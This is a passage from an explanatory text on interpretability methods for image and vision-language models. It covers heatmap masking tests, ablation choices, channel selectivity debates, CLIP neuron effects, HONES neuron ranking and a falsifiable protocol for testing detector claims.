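*AnswerMap* compares several kinds of map, including ordinary attention, on Qwen3-VL-4B. Its own method, which doesn't use attention, divides the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model one row or column at a time and asks whether it contains the object or answer in question. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row times that for its column. If the row's probability is 0.9, the cell gets 0.72 when the column's is 0.8, but only 0.09 when the column's is 0.1.

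The test hides the eight highest-valued of the 64 cells and counts how many previously correct answers change. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

| Map used to choose the cells | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| *AnswerMap* | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Hiding one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradients combined with attention | 36.8% | 17.1% |
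| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did better than random cells for questions about writing, and slightly worse for other questions. In another test, the model pointed at an object, and the researchers checked each map's value at that point. Ordinary attention had an AUC of 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance, while the maps made from strips had an AUC of 0.82. The low figure is for a whole layer, and individual heads in this model may still locate the object, since Kang and colleagues located objects well with three selected heads of other models.

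Combining the strips can also produce false bright spots in the heatmap. If an image has one cup in the top left corner and another in the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all get a "yes". Multiplying them gives four bright cells, two of them in corners without a cup. The map is also built from the model's answers to new questions about isolated strips, so it shows where the model can recognise something, which may differ from what it used to answer the original question.

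Masking tests can't completely establish that a heatmap reflects the model it describes. If the answer is written on a street sign, hiding the sign will ruin the answer of any model that reads it. A separate text detector could therefore produce a map that passes the test but contains no information about the model. To test how much a map depends on its model, researchers could exchange maps between two models that answer the same questions correctly. If hiding the regions marked in the other model's map harms a model's answers as much as hiding those marked in its own, its own map may show where the evidence is in the image, but it reveals little about how that model finds it.

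## Removing channels to find out what the network uses

Hiding part of an image changes every channel that responds to that part, so a masking test cannot show which of them mattered. To find out, researchers keep the image unchanged and alter a single channel inside the network. The results can still mislead, because removing a channel that the network uses may change nothing, and removing a channel may ruin the answers for reasons unrelated to its label.

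### What to put in the channel's place

The next layer's calculation needs a number from every channel, so removing a channel means replacing its value. Suppose a network computes a "vehicle" score as 1 + 0.5 × the value of a wheel channel. The channel's value is 6 for the bus photograph and 5 for a bicycle photograph, and its average over all images is 2.

| Replacement in the bus photograph | Channel value | Score | Change |
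|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Patching from the bicycle | 5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |

Zero ablation compares the network with one in which the channel is always inactive. If the channel had the value 6 on every image, zero ablation would lower every score by 3, even though the channel would carry no information about the image. Mean ablation would change nothing in that case, because it removes only the variation between images.

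Activation patching replaces a channel's value with its value from a run on another image. It measures how much of the difference between the outputs for the two images passes through the channel, so the result depends on the other image. Patching in the value from the bicycle image has a small effect because the bicycle has wheels too, but using a photograph of an empty road, where the channel's value is 0, would lower the score by 3. Patching can also restore a value, as S and colleagues did with damaged images.

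Each replacement can create a combination of values that never occurred in training. If a channel has the value 4 on half of the images and 0 on the rest, its mean of 2 never occurs. This may be why *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in small image classifiers. Those networks used ReLU, which often outputs exactly zero, so zero was a common value in training.

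### Two channels with the same information

Suppose channels A and B both have the value 2 when a picture contains wheels and 0 when it doesn't. The network answers "vehicle" if their sum is above 1.5. Half of the pictures contain wheels, so the mean of each channel is 1.

| Change | Sum for the bus | Sum for a lawn | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | both |
| A set to zero | 2 | 0 | both |
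| B set to zero | 2 | 0 | both |
| Both set to zero | 0 | 0 | lawn only |
| A set to its mean | 3 | 1 | both |
| Both set to their means | 2 | 2 | bus only |

A researcher who tested one channel at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, even though it cannot tell a bus from a lawn when both are removed. In this example, the researcher could get a hint from the sum, which falls from 4 to 2 when A is set to zero. If the network took the larger of the two values instead of their sum, setting A to zero would not change the result.

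Dropout, a common training method, can encourage such copies. It switches off a random share of the channels at each step, which discourages the network from depending on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout and then ablated more and more units. Accuracy on the training images hardly fell until they had removed about as large a share as dropout had switched off during training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels got worse much faster than networks trained on correct labels.

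Testing pairs of channels would catch the simplest cases, but LLaVA-1.5's 352,256 neurons form about 62 billion pairs, and there can be more than two copies.

### Do selective channels matter?

Many channels in an image classifier are selective, meaning that they are much more active on one class of images than on the others. Morcos and colleagues tested whether these channels are also the most important ones. They measured selectivity as

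(highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes).

A channel that averages 6 on buses and 2 on everything else scores 4/8, or 0.5. A channel active on only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero in three networks and measured how much the error on test images grew. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did not increase the error more than removing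 others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how a network works.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a channel does reduce accuracy on some classes, but averaging over all classes hides the loss. Three of the four had worked on Network Dissection. They removed single channels from AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet and measured accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, one channel was active on beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. An average loss of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the net loss.

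The bed channel was fairly typical. For more than half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, though no single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than one point. With 365 classes, almost any change to the network will noticeably lower accuracy on the worst-hit class, so these figures need a control. Zhou and colleagues rotated the channels at random and removed the resulting mixtures one at a time. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing an original channel.

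They also removed several channels in a row, each time choosing the one whose removal most lowered a given class's score. Removing five channels lowered that score by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random channels made almost no difference. Choosing channels by their effect guarantees some of this gap, but the results also show that a class depends on a group of channels rather than on one.

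They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's IoU scores with Network Dissection's concepts, which class removing the channel would harm most. On two networks that the classifier had not seen, it was right for 198 of the 512 channels (38.67%). Guessing at random among 365 classes would be right less than 1% of the time. A channel's match with pixel annotations therefore carries information about how the network uses it, although the classifier chose the wrong class for most channels. Class selectivity predicted the class correctly for 195 channels, so the two measures did about equally well.

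### Training without selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, object that ablation tests a network that learned its task with the channel in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective channels. They also point out that redundancy can hide the importance of a property that many channels share.

They therefore added −α times the network's average selectivity to the usual training loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. They trained each version 20 times from different random weights. The table shows the results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

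| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |

Discouraging selectivity at first improved the Tiny ImageNet network, which lost accuracy only when selectivity fell to about 0.10. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% loss. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy was only about 25%.

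A network could satisfy this penalty by moving its selectivity from single channels into mixtures of them. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixtures they could find. In all but the last two convolutional layers, stronger penalties made these mixtures less selective too, so the selectivity had not just moved. In the last two, the most selective mixtures stayed about as selective as before, so the information about classes may have moved into mixtures rather than disappeared. These late layers matter most to the dispute because Zhou and colleagues had found their clearest class-specific damage in AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

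The three studies are compatible. In an ordinary classifier, removing one selective channel usually does little damage overall but can badly damage performance on a few classes. A network trained differently can perform the same task with channels that are much less selective. The training experiment does not show that an ordinary network ignores its selective channels, because it produces a different network with different channels.

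All three studies also measure selectivity for the classes in the task, which is different from how well a channel matches a concept. Suppose a channel has the value 6 on images with wheels and 0 on all others, and five of ten classes have wheels. Its highest class average is 6 and its average over the other nine classes is 2.67, so its selectivity is only 0.38, although it detects wheels perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to channels selective for features rather than classes.

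### Following a neuron's effect through CLIP

In a transformer, a neuron with an important role can seem to have almost no effect. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies the version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Each layer adds its result to every token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The output comes from the classification token alone, so a neuron's direct effect is what it adds to that token's vector.

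Suppose a neuron is active on a patch that shows a wheel but inactive on the classification token. Its direct effect is zero. But later attention heads can carry what it added to the patch over to the classification token, and from there it reaches the output. Gandelsman and colleagues call this the second-order effect. For each later head and each token, they multiply

the neuron's value at the token × the attention that the classification token pays to it × the neuron's output direction after passing through the head,

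and add up the results. If the neuron has the value 3 on the wheel patch and two later heads give that patch weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the effect is 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.8, assuming that both heads pass on the neuron's direction unchanged.

Ordinary ablation captures the effect of this route together with everything that later layers do in response. Gandelsman and colleagues compared the two by mean-ablating all the neurons of layer 9 in a 12-layer model. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when they replaced the neurons' values and let the rest of the network run, and 29.6% when they replaced only the second-order contributions in the output. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of the network make up for what is missing.

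The 29.6% reflects how much these neurons contribute in the intact network, while the 52.3% reflects how well CLIP performs without them. The lower figure comes from an output that the network would never compute by itself, because the change did not affect the later layers.

Each neuron also had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and replacing its effect with the mean on the others made little difference to accuracy. A test on a random sample of images could easily miss such a neuron. Gandelsman and colleagues then looked for short texts that, according to CLIP, fit the direction of each neuron's effect. For one neuron in layer 9, they found "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", as well as a description of a stretch limousine. They used these links between concepts to generate pictures combining concepts that share neurons with the wrong class, and the pictures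 often fooled CLIP. As in Goh and colleagues' study, interpreting the neurons helped to predict the model's mistakes.

### Ranking neurons across four tasks

In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) applied ablation to two models that write text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 12,000 COCO photographs for four tasks: answering a question, reading the text in a marked box, writing a caption, and finding the right caption among 50. Their method, HONES, ranks the neurons for each task in four steps.

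1. Replace the output of one attention head with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measure how much the task score falls. Keep the heads that matter most, 30 in LLaVA and 25 in Qwen.
2. For each neuron, multiply its value at the last input token by its output weights, and measure how strongly the result favours the words of the correct answer.
3. Disable each important head in turn and record how much the neuron's contribution falls, ignoring any rise.
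4. Average these falls, giving more weight to more important heads, and rank all the neurons by the result.

Suppose a neuron contributes 0.8 to the correct answer. Its contribution falls to 0.5 when head A is disabled and rises to 0.9 when head B is disabled. The fall is 0.3 for head A and 0 for head B, because a rise counts as 0. If head A has a weight of 0.7 in the average and head B has 0.3, the neuron's score is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.21.

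Wang and colleagues ranked each model's neurons using 7,000 photographs, then switched off the top 1% (about 3,500 neurons in LLaVA) and tested the model on 3,000 other photographs. The table shows how much of its score each model lost, for questions alone and on average over the four tasks.

| Neurons switched off | LLaVA, questions | LLaVA, average | Qwen, questions | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
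| Top 1% by HONES | 27.3% | 18.4% | 36.5% | 21.9% |
| Top 1% by HONES with random heads | 9.7% | 6.9% | 13.0% | 11.6% |
| Most active 1% | 6.8% | 8.9% | 22.1% | 12.0% |
| Random 1% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

These losses are shares of the original score, so 27.3% means LLaVA's accuracy on questions fell from 65.2% to 47.4%. LLaVA lost 19.0% on reading text, 19.8% on captions and 7.4% on finding captions. A ranking based on activation patching of groups of neurons came closer to HONES, with losses on questions of 18.0% for LLaVA and 20.1% for Qwen, but took about ten times as long.

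The random neurons came from all layers, while the HONES neurons were concentrated in the middle and late ones. Random neurons from the same layers would have been a stricter control. The most active neurons and the version with random heads partly make up for this, since both do clearly less damage than HONES.

Some entries in the paper look like copying errors. For three of the comparison methods, the loss on reading text is exactly the same in LLaVA and Qwen (15.50% for the most active neurons, for example). In a later test on other datasets, the four largest losses are identical to Qwen's losses on the original photographs. The claim that the results carry over to other datasets depends on these entries, but the main comparison does not.

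### Which tasks share neurons

Many of the top neurons were important for only one task, and others for several. Wang and colleagues switched off each group separately. The table gives LLaVA's losses in percent, and a negative loss means the score improved.

| Neurons switched off | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Finding captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important only for questions | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
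| Important only for reading text | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Important only for captions | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Important only for finding captions | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| Important for all four tasks | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.1 |

Removing a group of channels that was important for one task mainly lowered the score on that task. This pattern is more informative than a single large drop in score, because general damage to the model would lower all four scores.

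For every task, though, removing a group of neurons shared with question answering did the most harm. Removing the neurons shared by question answering and finding captions lowered LLaVA's performance by 10.7% on question answering and 6.3% on finding captions. For writing captions, removing the neurons shared with question answering and reading text did the most harm, lowering performance by 14.3%.

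Wang and colleagues suspected that writing in the photographs explained this last result, so they covered the writing and repeated the test. The loss fell to 4.4%, while the loss from neurons shared only by questions and captions rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. Qwen showed the same reversal. The neurons a model needs for a task therefore depend on what is in the picture, so an ablation result holds only for the kind of images tested.

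HONES also scales neurons up or down instead of switching them off, training only one factor per neuron. Scaling the chosen neurons raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions from 65.2% to 67.3%, compared with 65.3% for random neurons. This is further evidence that the chosen neurons affect the answers, but it does not label them with visual concepts such as "wheel", because HONES ties neurons to tasks and to the words of correct answers.

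### When a few neurons stop the whole model

A neuron can also be so important to the model that removing it doesn't show whether it represents a particular concept. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked LLaVA-1.5-7B's neurons by their average activity while the model described photographs, then switched them off one by one. After five neurons, the model could no longer produce meaningful text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 2.2 to 8,820 on photographs of dogs.

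Removing these five neurons caused the collapse for all ten kinds of object that Lu and colleagues tested, including sofas and cups, and even when the input contained no image. If a researcher had named one of the neurons "dog" because it was active on photographs of dogs, removing the five would stop the model from recognising dogs, which would seem to confirm the name. Tests on other objects and on plain text would expose the mistake, but a random control would not, because removing equal numbers of random neurons had a negligible effect.

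In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues switched off output channels of the feed-forward blocks, and removing four was enough to make the model collapse. InstructBLIP, another model of similar size, collapsed only after they had removed at least 1,000 neurons or output channels, with the number depending on the kind of object. A set of 1,200 neurons is about 0.3% of the neurons in the language model. Lu and colleagues call 1,200 neurons an extremely small fraction of the model's parameters, but each neuron has thousands of parameters.

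Damage to the visual parts had a different effect. After Lu and colleagues switched off 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's image encoder, the model still wrote fluent text, but the text no longer matched the picture. A drop in accuracy alone would not distinguish this failure from a collapse of the model's output.

The collapse is hard to reconcile with the HONES study, in which switching off the most active 1% of neurons in the same model lowered performance on questions by only 6.8%. If the five neurons are among the most active, that test should have caused a collapse too. The two teams measured activity at different points in the feed-forward block and may have switched neurons off at different tokens. Switching off both lists of neurons with the same code would show whether these differences in method explain the conflicting results.

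Mean ablation would also help to explain the collapse. If the five neurons have large values that barely change between inputs, later layers may rely on those values as constants. The model would then still work with the neurons set to their means, and the collapse would come from the unusual value of zero rather than from lost information.

### Testing a claim that the network uses a detector

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers too rarely state what result would prove their interpretation wrong. They also warn against assuming that a single neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of a network's behaviour. A claim such as "the network uses this channel to detect wheels" needs several tests, with the expected results written down in advance.

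1. Score the channel against wheel labels on new images, with a chance baseline, and check that its activity falls when an edit removes only the wheels.
2. Mean-ablate the channel and ask questions whose answers depend on wheels. Compare the loss with that from other channels in the same layer that are about equally active.
3. With the channel still ablated, ask about other objects and give the model plain text. These answers should hardly change.
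4. Take two versions of a photograph, one with wheels and one edited to remove them. Copy the channel's map from the version with wheels into the run on the other. The model should become more likely to report wheels, much as the Doom agent walked to pillars when it received a map of them.
5. If ablation has no effect, repeat the test with groups of channels that respond to the same images.

The fourth test works better with a photograph and an edited version of it than with two unrelated photographs, because the copied map fits the rest of the picture and its values stay within the usual range. The table shows how the main explanations differ.

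| Explanation | Matches wheel labels | Ablation harms answers about wheels | Ablation harms other answers | Copying the map adds wheels to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network uses it as a wheel detector | yes | yes | hardly | yes |
| It has no effect on the output | yes | no | no | no |
| Other channels carry the same information | yes | no | no | possibly |
| The whole model depends on it | possibly | yes | yes | no |
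| It responds to wheels and clocks | yes | yes | yes, about clocks | possibly |

The researcher may be unable to tell the second and third explanations apart until they remove a group of channels. If the answers about wheels get worse only when the whole group is removed, the evidence supports a claim about the group, and the single channel is at most one of several channels that carry the same information. A channel that responds to both wheels and clocks can pass every test if none of the questions mention clocks. The questions about other objects should therefore cover any other objects in the images that activate the channel.
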